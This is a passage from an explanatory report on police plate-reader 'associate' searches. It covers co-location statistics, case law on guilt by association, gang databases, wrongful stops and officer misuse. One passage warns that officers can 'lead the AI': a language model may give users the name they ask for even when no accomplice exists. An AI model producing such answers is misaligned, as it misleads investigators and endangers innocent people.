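OS Investigate's reported minimum count is also three, and 19 out of 20 Flickr pairs with three coincidences were not contacts. *Not-so-confidential confidantes* (2010), Cornell University's announcement of the study, nevertheless described three coincidences as enough to predict a connection with high probability. Both could be right, because the probability rises when the areas are smaller and the times closer together. Crandall also thought the figures were probably too low, since many users keep their contact lists private.

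The researchers explained the steep rise from three to five with a simple model. It has M people, each with one friend, and N places. On any day, two friends go somewhere together with probability β, and otherwise each picks a place at random. For a pair that coincides on k days in a row:

odds of friendship ≈ (1 + β(N − 1))^k ÷ M

With 7,500 people, 100 places and a β of 5%, each coincidence multiplies the odds by about six. That gives a probability of about 3% after three coincidences and 50% after five, fairly close to the Flickr results.

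The odds grow much more slowly on a busy road. In the commuter example, each co-occurrence multiplies the odds by only about three, and each morning without one lowers them by about 30%.

The Flickr study also counted coincidences differently. It counted several coincidences in one place only once, as Pham and colleagues point out. Five coincidences therefore meant five different regions, which few strangers would share by accident. Two commuters who passed the same cameras in one region every morning for a year would have had only one coincidence. This way of counting would be a strength on roads, though Pham and colleagues list it as a weakness of the method.

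To rule out friendships that came from the photos, the researchers compared photos taken after a certain date only with contacts made before it. Crandall accepted that people may take more pictures when they are with friends, which would strengthen the pattern. But thousands of strangers photograph the same concerts, which would weaken it. Plate readers record routine trips as well as social ones, so they lack the first bias but have a lot of the second.

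A year earlier, Nathan Eagle, Alex Pentland and David Lazer had tracked the phones of 94 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for nine months. The phones logged calls and used Bluetooth to detect other participants' phones within about ten yards. The researchers also asked participants who their friends were, and could infer 95% of those friendships from the phone data alone.

Pham and colleagues report that communication was the best predictor of friendship in that study, followed by the number of places two people had in common and then by proximity. Plate readers don't record communication, and they measure the other two only roughly. The participants also came from a single institution, so there were far fewer strangers to mistake for friends than on a public road.

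Other attempts have been less accurate. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018), a survey of research, describes one at EPFL, a Swiss university, that used Wi-Fi access points to detect meetings between students and work out whether they were friends, classmates or neither. The best settings gave a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 20%. If 100 of every 1,000 pairs were friends, a test with those rates would identify 60 of them and wrongly label 180 other pairs as friends.

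The survey also describes a Wi-Fi study that succeeded more than 85% of the time. It relied on data about how long people spent together, how close together they were, and whether they were at home, at work or at leisure. A plate reader provides none of this because it captures each car for only a moment.

### Crowded roads and private places

Pham and colleagues' method of discounting crowded places shows how little a meeting on a main road is worth. They gave each place a weight based on its location entropy, a measure of how many different people use it:

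H = −Σ P ln P, and weight = exp(−H)

P is one visitor's share of all visits to the place, and the sum runs over all its visitors. If N people visit equally often, the weight is 1/N.

They fitted their model to check-ins from the western United States and tested it on check-ins from the east. At one setting, 80% of the friendships it predicted were real, and it found 70% of the friendships that existed. A looser setting found 82% of them, but only 70% of its predictions were right. The test left out pairs who had met fewer than two times, because almost no method could have predicted whether they were friends.

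Applied to cars, the formula gives a weight of 1/20,000 to a camera that 20,000 drivers pass equally often, and 1/2 to a driveway that two drivers share. One co-occurrence in the driveway would therefore count as much as 10,000 at the camera. Most plate readers are on busy roads, so they miss the meetings in quiet places that would reveal a friendship.

The size of a group matters for the same reason. *Inferring High Quality Co-Travel Networks* (2013), a study of airline passengers, argues that two strangers who share three flights in a large tour group should count as more weakly tied than two acquaintances who appear together once in a small group. Cars released together by a traffic light resemble the tour group, but their drivers are even less connected because they didn't sign up for the same trip.

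Newer software can learn such distinctions from data. In *TraXion*, Hsu, Shahabi and colleagues (2026) describe a model that examines each visit alongside other people's visits to the same place at about the same time. They then train it further for particular tasks, including predicting social ties, which requires examples of people known to be connected. A vendor would need similar examples for drivers. A list of drivers police have already linked would be a poor substitute, because the software would learn to repeat any mistakes in it.

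Even strict rules for counting encounters may not identify friends. Raipat, Aldrich and Yabe (2026), in *Disaster-induced behavioral change restructures social networks toward bonding ties*, used phone locations to study communities hit by a 2021 wildfire in Colorado. They counted two people as connected only if the pair were within 30 meters of each other for more than five minutes at a place such as a café, park or library. They used only data from evenings and weekends and excluded the areas around each person's home and workplace. In a stricter check, they required meetings at two or more places at least 100 meters apart. Even so, they treated the resulting ties as opportunities to interact, not as evidence of friendship.

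Similar filters would remove most commutes, school runs and shift changes from an associate search. But to avoid mistaking strangers for associates, the software would first have to infer where every driver lives and works, including thousands whom the police have no interest in.

### Phones follow people, but cars change drivers

Most people carry their own phone, so its movements are a fairly good record of one person's. A shared car's record is less informative. Suppose two households each have one car, shared equally by two adults, and cameras record the cars together on three separate days. There are four possible pairs of drivers. If chance decides who drives each day, the probability that the same pair drove on all three days is 1 in 16. The true probability is often higher because the same person usually makes a particular trip, but the cars' record alone doesn't show who that person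 is.

This is also a problem for methods that look for stable habits. Hsu and colleagues' model assumes that each record has a persistent "signature", meaning a typical pattern of places. A family car might have two signatures, one for each parent, and a rental car gets a new one with every customer.

An associate search also misses people who ride in the same car. They are more obviously traveling together than people in two cars, but their car has only one plate, so there is no co-occurrence to find. The search would have missed the accomplice in the Fort Wayne shooting case for this reason.

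Even when each record follows one person, two people recorded close together may be travelling together one day and unaware of each other on another. *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* describes how Melbourne researchers looked for the fare card of Peter Tonoli, an acquaintance who had once left a seminar with Chris, one of the researchers, and boarded the same tram. Four cards matched that trip. The researchers ruled out two concession cards and one that had hardly been used, which left Tonoli's. They then found a second occasion when Chris and Tonoli seemed to have been on the same tram without noticing each other.

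The two men knew each other, but they had traveled together only once. A count would give both tram rides the same weight.

Researchers who study encounters tend to be careful about inferring a relationship from proximity. *Emergence of encounter networks due to human mobility* links people who checked in near each other in New York or Tokyo within the same hour, and states that nothing more is known about them, not even whether they were moving together. *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* builds one network of people with known social ties and another of people who often turn up at the same places. In its phone data, two people have a social tie only if each has called the other.

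Frequent meetings are some evidence of a social connection. *Familiar Strangers* found that people who cross paths more often tend to be closer in the network of phone contacts, even if they never call each other. But being closer may only mean having a friend of a friend in common.

### True links that mislead

The errors described so far involve cars that the software should not have linked or people it could not detect. Police can also draw the wrong conclusion from a real link. The table applies the claims to ordinary and less ordinary pairs.

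| Who is in the cars | Did they travel together? | Do they know each other? |
|---|---|---|
| Spouses with a car each | Sometimes | Yes |
| A carpool in one car | Yes, but the search cannot see it | Yes |
| Neighbors | Rarely | Perhaps |
| Co-workers on one shift | Rarely | Perhaps |
| Members of one congregation | Rarely | Usually |
| A stalker and the person followed | Only the stalker intended it | Often |
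| A suspect and someone in a borrowed car | Yes | Yes, but the owner may know neither the suspect nor the trip |

Marriage is probably the most common link that is both real and innocent. Spouses share a home and perhaps a route to work, and their cars may go to the same family events at weekends. Many of the better tests for convoys would rank a spouse's car highly, because couples do travel together on unusual routes. A more accurate search could therefore move an innocent person up the list.

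If the driver of the target car attends a weekly religious service, the list of associates could be mostly fellow worshippers. Police would learn little about a crime from that list, but they might learn the driver's religion.

Two cars may appear together repeatedly because one driver is following the other. The reported rule counts cars both ahead of and behind the target, so a search on a stalker's plate could list the victim as an associate, and a search on the victim's plate could list the stalker. The second result might be very useful to police if they already knew that somebody was following the victim, but "associate" would be misleading in both cases. An unmarked police car that tailed a suspect for a week could also appear near the top of the suspect's list.

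The order of the cars can be a reason to ask whether one driver was following the other. If two cars were equally likely to be in front on any trip, there would be a 1 in 32 chance of the same one being behind on all of six separate trips. That pattern wouldn't prove stalking, because a friend who doesn't know the way also stays behind. The same order at six cameras on one trip would be much weaker evidence, since cars often keep the same order for miles.

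The stolen cars in the West Midlands give an even clearer reversal. If police searched for vehicles that traveled with the thief's own car, the stolen car might rank first. The two cars did travel together during a crime, and both drivers took part in it, so all four claims are true of the drivers, but the stolen car's registered owner is the victim.

Borrowed cars cause a similar confusion. If a burglar's accomplice borrows a cousin's car and drives it in convoy with the burglar, the search can correctly link the two cars, but the accomplice's car is registered to the cousin. Checking the plate again would not reveal the mistake, because the plate was correct. Police would need a picture of the driver, a witness, or an account from the cousin that they could verify.

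### When software adds names

Linking a person to a car, as OS Investigate can reportedly do, requires at least three more inferences: that the registration is up to date, that the owner was driving, and that the commercial database record is for the right person of that name.

Suppose these are true 95%, 70% and 90% of the time, and that errors are independent. The software would then attach the right person to a car about 60% of the time. It would name both drivers in a pair correctly about 36% of the time, even if the two cars had definitely traveled together. These rates are illustrative, but the true rates would multiply in the same way. A confidence score for the link between the cars would not include any of these errors.

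Mistakes about names are harder to notice than mistakes about plates. A detective can catch a plate mistake if the photo shows a red Ford and the registration is for a blue Honda. But if the database has confused two people called Maria Garcia, the address, relatives and any online account with pictures can all be accurate for a real person who was never in the car.

The extra records also provide many more chances to find something suspicious. Suppose one adult in ten in a town has an arrest record, and the tool returns 20 unconnected strangers. The chance that at least one of them has a record is 88%. If the software also looks up five relatives of each, that adds 100 people, and it is almost certain that someone in the group has a record. An officer might focus on the name with an old arrest, although the arrest doesn't show that this car, rather than the other 19, was traveling with the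 target.

Other records can correct a misleading link if police use them carefully. A shared home address suggests that two cars belong to a couple, which gives an ordinary explanation for most of their shared sightings. A work schedule could explain why two nurses' cars are often seen together. Calls between two people just before both cars left for the scene of a burglary would be evidence, independent of the cameras, that they had planned the trip. Police would still need to tie the phones to the drivers, since a call between the cars' owners proves little if both had lent out their cars.

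Identity records are less useful when they only repeat an inference from the camera search. If a detective relies on that search to write in a case file that one person is an "associate" of another, a later search of case files may return the note. The two records would then appear to agree, though both came from the same few sightings. The detective could prevent this by noting which cameras recorded the cars and when, and that nobody had identified the drivers.

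## When is association with a suspect grounds for suspicion?

Even when police know who was driving two cars and that the drivers are friends, they have to decide how much the friendship should count against either driver. Guilt by association means treating someone as guilty, or as a suspect, only because of the people they know or are near. Police can legitimately use an association as one piece of evidence if they also have something that distinguishes the person from the suspect's other acquaintances.

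The burglar described earlier has one accomplice and 19 innocent friends and relatives. If a search lists all 20 of their cars and police know nothing else, each car has a 5% chance of being the accomplice's. Suppose a witness also saw the accomplice drive off in a white pickup, and one vehicle in 50 is a white pickup. In a town with 20,000 vehicles, about 400 fit that description, so the description alone gives each of them a 0.25% chance. But a white pickup that is also on the list has about a 72% chance of being the accomplice's.

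The 72% depends on the accomplice's car being on the list. If there is only an even chance of that, the figure falls to about 56%. It also depends on the witness describing the pickup without prompting. If detectives found a white pickup on the list and then asked the witness whether that was the one, the answer would be much weaker evidence.

### The US rule on being near a suspect

American police generally need probable cause to arrest or search someone. Probable cause means facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the suspect committed a crime or is carrying evidence of one. For a brief stop, police need only reasonable suspicion, a lower standard that still requires them to point to specific facts.

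In *United States v. Di Re* (1948), the US Supreme Court decided that a person does not lose protection from a search merely by being in a suspected car. According to Nakamura's *United States v. Di Re*, an informant called Reed told officers that a man named Buttitta was selling counterfeit ration coupons. Officers followed Buttitta's car to the place Reed had described. They found Reed inside, holding two coupons that he said came from Buttitta, and Michael Di Re was in the car with them. Officers arrested all three men and found counterfeit coupons on Di Re. Reed had accused Buttitta but not Di Re, and the Court ruled that the search was unlawful and the conviction could not stand.

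The US Supreme Court's *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979) extended this reasoning to a public place. Police had a warrant to search a tavern where they believed the bartender would have heroin for sale. They also searched the customers and found heroin on one of them, Ventura Ybarra. The Court held that a person's "mere propinquity" to suspects does not by itself give police probable cause to search that person. Before searching Ybarra, the officers knew nothing about him except that he was in the tavern.

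An older case, *Henry v. United States* (1959), is closer to a search for associates because it involved a suspect's friend and a car. Federal agents were investigating stolen whiskey and had heard a vague rumor about a man named Pierotti. They watched Pierotti and his friend Henry drive into an alley, pick up packages and drive away. The Court ruled that this did not give them probable cause to arrest Henry.

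Di Re, Ybarra and Henry all possessed something illegal, but the Court still ruled for them because police need grounds before they search. So if officers searched the drivers on a list of associates and found drugs in one car, the discovery would not show that the list justified the search.

The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003). A Baltimore County officer stopped a car with three men in it shortly after 3 a.m. and found $763 in the glove compartment and five bags of cocaine behind the back-seat armrest. None of the men would say who owned the drugs or the money, so police arrested all three. Joseph Pringle, the front-seat passenger, later confessed. The Court ruled unanimously that police already had probable cause when they arrested him.

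Pringle differed from the earlier cases because police had already found evidence of a crime, all three men could reach it, and no informant had singled out one of them. The Court also reasoned that people in a small private car are more likely to be working together than customers in a tavern. Some legal scholars objected that the decision lets police arrest people because of the company they keep. But it does not let police arrest every companion of a criminal. In a 2019 Minnesota case, a man drove another man to a hotel and waited in the car while his passenger carried out a drug deal. That did not give police probable cause to arrest the driver.

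### What a list of associates could justify

Di Re was riding in the suspect's car, and Ybarra was at the bar where the suspect worked. A driver on a list of associates may have been a mile away from the target, on a public road, and may never have seen the target's car. If being in the same car or room is not enough for a search, three co-occurrences within two minutes should not be enough either. Courts weigh all the facts of a case together, so it is uncertain how they would treat a particular ranking, but a place on the list should not justify an arrest or search by itself.

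It probably wouldn't justify a brief stop either. In *Sibron v. New York* (1968), an officer had watched a man talk with several known drug addicts over about eight hours. The Supreme Court held that this was not a reasonable basis for searching him. A plate reader provides weaker evidence of association than the officer had, because it does not record whether two drivers have met.

The evidence would be much stronger if the association happened during a crime. Suppose a car has just been stolen at 3 a.m. and passes four cameras on otherwise empty roads as it leaves the scene, and the same second car passes each camera five seconds later. Police would know that a thief was probably driving the first car, and they would have good reason to think the second driver was helping. If officers found the two cars still together, they would have a much better case for a stop than a month of shared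 commutes would give them.

Even a perfect list would often leave police with weaker grounds than they had in *Pringle*. If at least one of the three men in that car owned the cocaine, their average chance of owning it was at least one in three, compared with an average of one in 20 in the burglary example. But the Supreme Court has declined to define probable cause as a percentage, so no confidence score would automatically be high enough.

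Even without legal grounds for a stop, officers can look at the camera images, read reports their department already holds, and ask a driver to talk to them voluntarily. If those steps turn up other evidence, the shared sightings could help support a request for a warrant. A judge could weigh the sightings properly only if the officer explained where and when the cameras recorded the cars and how busy the roads were, details that the term "known associate" leaves out.

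### Chicago's list of people at risk

Police have used lists based on associations before. In 2013 the Chicago Police Department began using one, the Strategic Subjects List, which named people the department thought were at high risk of gun violence. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the first version in *Predictions put into practice* for the RAND Corporation, a research organization.

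The model counted how often police had arrested a person together with someone who later became a homicide victim. It also counted second-degree links, where someone arrested with the person had also been arrested with a later victim. Recent arrests counted for more. The department planned to list the 20 highest-scoring people in each district and everyone with the maximum score. After a review by police staff, the list had 426 names.

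The aim was to prevent shootings, but commanders got little guidance on how to do that. The researchers observed 48 presentations by commanders, and in more than two thirds of them nobody mentioned the list. In most districts the intervention probably amounted to more contact with police. People on the list were about 50% more likely than similar people off it to have at least one police contact card in the following year.

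Chicago had 405 homicides in the year after the department introduced the list, and three of the victims were on it. After adjusting for criminal history and other factors, Saunders and colleagues found that people on the list were no less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a homicide or shooting. But they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting.

That last figure is uncertain because it is based on nine arrests among people on the list and five in the matched comparison group. The study's margin of error implies a range of about 1.2 to 6.7. More police contact did not explain the difference. The department's explanation was that when there was a shooting, officers used the list of likely victims as a list of possible suspects.

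This may have helped police catch people who had shot someone. The researchers acknowledged that possibility, but they counted arrests, not convictions, so the study cannot show how many of the nine were guilty. It does show that officers may use a ranking for something other than its original purpose, especially if nobody tells them how to use it.

Like the associate search, the Chicago model counted links between people and ranked the results. Its links were better evidence because police had identified both people and arrested them together. It also predicted whether a person would become a homicide victim, which researchers could check. OS Investigate's ranking, as reported, makes no comparable prediction. If an associate turns out to have nothing to do with a crime, Flock could say it only claimed that the cars had been near each other.

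Prediction did improve in Chicago. The model's developers said that 29% of the top 400 people on a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That is impressive for a rare event, but 71% were not involved.

Later versions also scored far more people. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), about 400,000 people had a score by July 2018, because the department now scored everyone arrested in the previous four years. By then the model no longer counted co-arrests. The department replaced the scores in January 2019, after nearly two and a half years without an update, and ended the program that November.

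The inspector general also asked police what the scores meant. Of the people with a score, 16.3% were confirmed gang members. One district commander thought about 95% were gang members or their associates, and an intelligence officer thought all of them were. Both officers took any score, not just a high one, as a sign of gang membership, even though an arrest for a nonviolent misdemeanor was enough to get a score.

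### Gang databases

CalGang, a database that California police use to share information about suspected gang members, comes closer to a list of associates. Officers generally need two reasons from a set list to add someone, and being seen with documented gang members counts as one. The California State Auditor's *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016) found that agencies had used this reason for 44% of initial entries. More than 150,000 people were in the database at the time.

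The auditor checked the records of 100 people at four law enforcement agencies. The agencies did not have enough evidence to include 13 of them in the database. The auditor also checked 98 entries recording that someone had been with gang members and found that 28 lacked support. For some of those 28, the reports had no mention of anyone else being there.

One man in Sonoma County's records had told jail staff that he was not currently in the gang and did not want to be housed with its members, but CalGang listed him as having admitted membership. The only supported reason for his entry was that an officer had seen him in the garage of a house that a documented gang member had left.

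These figures measure whether agencies had evidence for their entries, so some of the 13 people may still have been gang members. Four agencies are also too few to represent the whole state. Still, 23% of all the reasons for inclusion that the auditor checked lacked support. The database contained 42 people who were less than a year old when police added them, according to their recorded birth dates, and 28 of them were recorded as having admitted to gang membership.

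Plate readers would avoid some of these problems. Each co-occurrence has two time-stamped records, so a supervisor could check that both cars were there, at least until Flock deletes the sightings. But co-occurrence is a much weaker kind of association than an officer on the street can observe, because the officer can see whether two people are talking, sharing a car or ignoring each other.

CalGang also shows how a label can make later evidence seem stronger. When the auditor questioned an entry for a man arrested with ammunition, an official in Sonoma replied that possession of ammunition by a gang member is a gang crime. That reasoning assumes the man was a gang member, which the entry was supposed to help establish. Police could make the same mistake with a list of associates. They might ignore a neighbor who parks near the target's house, but suspect the same driver of being a lookout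 once software has labeled the driver an associate.

Chicago's gang records had similar weaknesses. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Follow-Up Inquiry on CPD's Gang Database* reports that in 2019 the department kept gang information in at least 18 forms and record systems. It had no process for telling people they had been labeled as gang members or letting them contest the label. StateScoop's *Chicago police's gang database is disorganized and inaccurate, report finds* reports that the records listed more than 15,000 people as gang members without naming a gang or giving a reason. However, 80% of the people in the records had told officers their gang affiliation when they were arrested.

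Innocent people on a list of associates would also have trouble correcting it, because they would probably never know they were on it. The website Have I Been Flocked lets drivers check whether someone has searched for their plate, but a log of the plates officers entered would not show the associates' plates that a search returned.

### Stops and arrests after plate-reader errors

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an associate ranking leading to harm. This is only weak evidence that the search is harmless, because OS Investigate is still in testing and people whom police investigate because of a convoy search may never learn what drew attention to them. The best-documented recent failures involve misidentified cars, but they show how carefully officers check a computer match before acting on it.

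Joel Feder, an automotive journalist, was testing the press-fleet Range Rover with the misreported New Jersey plate. Feder writes in *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over 'Stolen' Plates* that police had been following the car through Flock alerts for days. When he and his wife returned to it after an errand in Plymouth, Minnesota, in June 2026, four police cars boxed them in and officers approached with their hands on their guns.

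An officer later showed Feder the camera image on a phone. It clearly showed the small middle digits that would have distinguished his plate from the one police wanted. Jaguar Land Rover had lost the plate that started the alerts at a photo shoot in Los Angeles, so that plate had not been stolen either.

Schneier quotes Flock's answer that the software had found the characters police asked for. The company said officers want alerts for partial plates because a witness may remember only part of one, and that it tries to train officers to compare the alert with the picture. This is a reasonable way to handle partial plates, but it relies on someone making the comparison.

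An officer told Feder that Flock cameras were tracking four other cars with similar plates around Minnesota that week. In Pickup Truck Talk's *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop* (2026), another journalist describes being stopped because of the same error in a Range Rover Sport with a different plate.

The San Diego case had worse consequences. Times of San Diego reports that police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking in November 2025. They tried to stop one, but it sped off before they could read its plate. A Flock camera photographed a red Alfa Romeo five miles away 23 seconds after the attempted stop. One car would have had to travel about 780 miles an hour to be in both places. A detective still identified the photographed car as the one that fled, based on its red paint and dark windows.

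Officers found the second car and arrested the three men who had been in it, including Hugo Parra, a passenger. The victim had described a man in a gray hoodie, but Parra was wearing a white one. Police brought the victim to look at the men, and he said he recognized Parra by his jacket, beard and skin color. Officers found no weapon in the car. Parra spent nearly a month in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges.

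Parra and the driver, Ariel Beltran, each filed a claim for $1.5 million, arguing that other Flock cameras along their route could have confirmed where they had been. Their lawyer says the city has denied the claims. The Institute for Justice (2026), a legal group that has collected cases of wrongful plate-reader stops, cites theirs as an example of officers misinterpreting the data.

Police had two pieces of evidence against Parra, the camera match and the victim's identification, but the victim saw him only because the match had led police to the wrong car. The identification could not correct that mistake, and it may have made officers more confident that they had the right man.

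### How wording can make a weak match look strong

The way software presents a result can encourage this kind of overconfidence. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer too much, either by following its answer despite contrary evidence or by missing something because the computer did not flag it. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, participants made both errors in a simulated flight task. Those with a usually reliable computer aid did worse at monitoring than those without one. Some followed the aid's wrong advice even though it contradicted other instruments they knew were always right.

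Police work differs from flying a simulator, and detectives have more time to think than pilots. But like the pilots, the San Diego detective had reliable contradictory information, in this case the time and place printed with the photograph. Detectives using an associate search might have no such information, because a picture of two cars can't show that their drivers are strangers.

Letting officers write their own requests adds another source of error to OS Investigate. Chad Marlow's warning that they can "lead the AI" resembles the objection to leading questions in court. A request to find criminal patterns implies that there are some, and language models tend to give users what they ask for. An officer who asks which of a suspect's associates helped with a burglary may get a name even if none of them did.

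Prewritten prompts don't solve this problem. According to The Next Web, critics worry that a preset search can make weak statistical evidence seem as ordinary as any other records check. A registration lookup returns a fact from a government record, and a list of associates may seem equally factual if it appears in the same window and format.

Even if the model adds nothing of its own, the choice of words matters. Here are two ways to describe the stranger's car from the small-town example, assuming that the confidence score measures the share of the target's sightings:

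| Possible wording | What an officer might conclude |
|---|---|
| Top associate, confidence 0.8 | The drivers know each other, and the software is 80% sure |
| Passed the same cameras within two minutes on four of five occasions, all around 8 a.m. on weekdays | The drivers may have the same commute |

Both descriptions are accurate under the reported rule. The second would take up one more line on the screen and give the officer an innocent explanation to check.

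A ranking always has a top entry, so even if a target has no accomplice, the software can still put first a commuter who regularly passes the same cameras at similar times. Officers would be less likely to misread the ranking if the tool could return an empty list when no car stood out from ordinary traffic.

### Do police check their leads?

The usual reply to these concerns is that the results are only leads, and officers will look for other evidence before acting. This is a good answer in principle. Police follow up anonymous tips, most of which are probably worse evidence than a camera record, and a false lead does little harm if a detective checks it quietly and drops it.

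CalGang, California's gang database, had a written rule that entries should only direct officers to reports held elsewhere, and that only those reports could support an arrest or a search warrant. Officials told the California State Auditor that being in the database therefore had little effect on anyone. But the auditor found at least four appeal cases that referred to CalGang as support for expert opinions or official conclusions about gang membership. Three agencies admitted using it to screen people for jobs or military service, which the rules also prohibited. Officers who did look up the underlying reports would often have found nothing useful.

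Stronger oversight came after people had already been in the database for years. After an internal audit by the Los Angeles police, California's justice department restricted the use of that force's entries and urged every other agency to check its own, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2015-130 Recommendation 12 Responses*.

Examples of failure give a biased picture, because the news doesn't cover officers who see that an alert has the wrong plate and ignore it. This must happen often, since if 71% of the alerts in Roseville's analysis really came from misreads, officers presumably dismissed most of them without stopping anyone. No available figures show how often police check a match properly, so a failure rate can't be calculated from the wrongful stops.

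These cases show that a rule requiring checks isn't enough by itself. In Plymouth, an officer only had to compare seven characters with the original report, and police had several days to do it. In San Diego, the detective only had to compare two times and two places. Checking an association takes much more work, because officers have to find out who was driving, whether the drivers know each other and what else might explain the sightings.

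A useful check also has to be independent of the list. A witness who identifies someone after police have detained them, or an old case note that came from an earlier camera search, may only repeat a mistake in the list. One test is to remove the ranking from the case and see whether the remaining evidence points to this driver more than to the other 19. Officers should look for evidence that the driver was not involved. A camera sighting of the driver's car across town during the burglary is better evidence about the car's role than any number of shared commutes.

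## Can the search be turned on anyone, and what limits it?

Alex Marthews, national chair of Restore The Fourth, a group that campaigns against mass surveillance, warned that Flock's software "can be targeted against anyone." Kresak interviewed him for a 29 August 2026 article about OS Investigate. Marthews was talking about the system in general, not the associate search, and mainly about the future. "Governments change, ideologies change, state enemies change," he said, so people who accept the system today could be its targets in ten years.

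Almost any car that passes the cameras could appear on a list of associates, so the warning is close to literally true of the people a search might return. It is less certain that any officer could run the search on any plate, because that depends partly on controls that outsiders can't see.

### Who can be a target, and who can search?

The cameras record cars whether or not anyone suspects their drivers. The public broadcaster WHRO (2026) reports that Flock cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, photographed the car of Lee Schmidt, a plaintiff in a lawsuit over the cameras, 475 times in four and a half months, or about 24 times a week. If 40 other cars passed within two minutes each time, as in the earlier traffic example, an associate search on Schmidt's plate would use about 970 sightings of other cars from one week and more than 4,000 from a month.

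Some vehicles may be exempt from searches. Slashdot's *Flock is Secretly Building a Powerful New Prompt-Based AI Tool for Police* reproduces parts of WIRED's article, including the prompt that searches for witnesses. The prompt contains a note that results "will not include whitelisted vehicles". This could refer to the filter for buses and business vans, but if agencies can add cars to the whitelist, officers could exempt their own. It is unclear from the extracts who controls the whitelist or whether it applies to associates.

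The press accounts mention no step requiring an officer to show that the target is a suspect. Officers have also searched ordinary plate records without having to show this. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) describes an Oklahoma case in which a deputy looked up a car on the highway. Judge Sara Hill could find no apparent reason for the search except the car's California plate. The deputy got a month of records, with more than 50 sightings in several states. If the deputy had been able to run an associate search, the same plate would have been enough to start it.

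For now, only the agencies testing OS Investigate can use it. Of its 69 prewritten prompts, 41 reportedly need no special permission, which suggests that an agency can restrict the other 28. It is unclear whether the associate search is one of those 28. Even if it is, the restriction might not matter much, since officers can also type their own requests. To stop an officer from getting a list of associates, Flock's servers would have to block the function that compiles it, not just hide the prompt. The code WIRED examined did not show whether they do.

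Officers have to give a reason, though the form doesn't seem to require any particular length or detail. Flock's existing searches suggest that this requirement does little by itself. Collins (2026), in *'I don't remember the case number leave me alone'*, reports that officers have searched the national network with bogus reasons, including the one quoted in the title. Corvin (2026), in *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches*, describes 1,200 log entries in which police used "loitering" labels to pull footage of people in cars and on foot. A typed reason can help a supervisor find improper searches, but only if somebody reads it, and by then the officer already has the results.

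### How officers have misused plate readers

In August 2026 The Washington Post counted at least 50 police officers and other officials accused of or charged with misusing plate readers. Flock cameras were involved in 46 of those cases, according to The Next Web. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Officers accused of turning Flock network into a women-stalking tool*, says the count came from police and court records and describes the officers as tracking women they knew. The Institute for Justice published a database of more than 100 cases of abuse the same month. The two collections probably overlap, so adding them would count some officers twice.

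These numbers don't measure how common misuse is. Some of the accused officers may be innocent, and 50 is a small number compared with the thousands of agencies that use the cameras. But the Post could count only misuse that somebody had noticed and reported. Flock's large share of the cases may reflect its large share of the market rather than cameras that are easier to abuse than a competitor's.

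In one of the worst cases, a Georgia police chief made 600 searches to track an ex-girlfriend and her daughter, a figure Kresak attributes to the Post. Plate searches could show him where a car had been. An associate search might also have shown who was with the mother and daughter, such as a new partner or a friend who had taken them in.

That would be especially dangerous for someone in hiding. Suppose a woman leaves an abusive officer and moves in with a friend the officer has never met. If the two women drive to the same places in separate cars, the friend's car could appear on a list of the woman's associates, and the linked records could give the officer the friend's address. If the woman leaves her own car behind, the officer could search her relatives' plates instead. Many false links on the list would not protect her much, because the officer already knows her neighbors and co-workers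 and could rule them out.

Beyond personal misuse such as stalking, agencies have used the system officially in ways that many people would object to. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, analyzed about 12 million logged Flock searches from December 2024 to October 2025 and found hundreds of searches connected with protests, made by more than 50 agencies. According to an anonymous activist website, the EFF also found that more than 80 agencies had used racially targeted search terms.

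A search connected with a protest may be legitimate, for example if police are looking for a driver who hit someone in the crowd. Counting log entries that mention protests can't distinguish such searches from attempts to identify people who were only marching. The logs also contain only what officers typed, so EFF's count would miss a protest search recorded as "investigation".

### What would a list of associates expose?

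If police entered a protest organizer's plate, the search might return the cars of others who attend the same meetings. The list would omit people who came by bus or rode in someone else's car, and it would probably include a few of the organizer's neighbors. But police could start questioning members without a complete list, and a neighbor they mistook for a member could suffer too.

Police already collect information about some lawful political activity. 404 Media obtained intelligence bulletins about opposition to Flock itself, which covered real vandalism of cameras but also warned about a national week of action that consisted mostly of public meetings and protests. In the bulletins, officials grouped people who damage cameras with people who campaign against them, which could make a camera opponent's plate seem like a reasonable place to start a search. The bulletins don't show that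 police searched the plates of people who attended the events.

A journalist's source might be easier to identify than a burglar's accomplice, even though both searches would return strangers. Suppose an agency wants to know which of 50 employees leaked a document. It enters the reporter's plate and checks whether any of the 50 appear as associates. In the first traffic example, where cars passed at random, about one driver in 10,000 qualified as an associate by chance, so the chance that at least one of the 50 employees would appear by chance is about 0.5%. A match would be a strong reason to look at that employee. But if the reporter and the employees all used the same commuter road, a match would mean very little. The search would also miss a source who arrived half an hour before the reporter.

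A search on one worshipper's car could reveal other members of the congregation. Marthews gave a related example, Calvary Chapel San Jose, which kept holding indoor services in defiance of Covid restrictions. He said the government later used phone location data to monitor attendance. The worshippers had no reason to expect this, and he thought people could be equally surprised by how the government uses tools like Flock's.

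For patients, the risk depends on how often they visit. People who go to a clinic for dialysis or addiction treatment may arrive at the same hour several times a week and quickly reach the threshold of three. Someone who visits once probably won't, unless several cameras line the road and the software counts each one. The search could also start from a clinic nurse's car, although other staff on the same shift would probably fill most of the list.

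According to the ACLU, a Texas officer searched Flock cameras across the country for a woman who had ended a pregnancy herself. But the police report described by 404 Media says police wanted to locate the woman and her children. Even if they were concerned for her safety, an associate search in a case like this could expose a friend who had helped her, and in a state that bans abortion the friend might have reason to fear prosecution. The ACLU also cites an abortion hotline that says its callers fear the state is tracking them.

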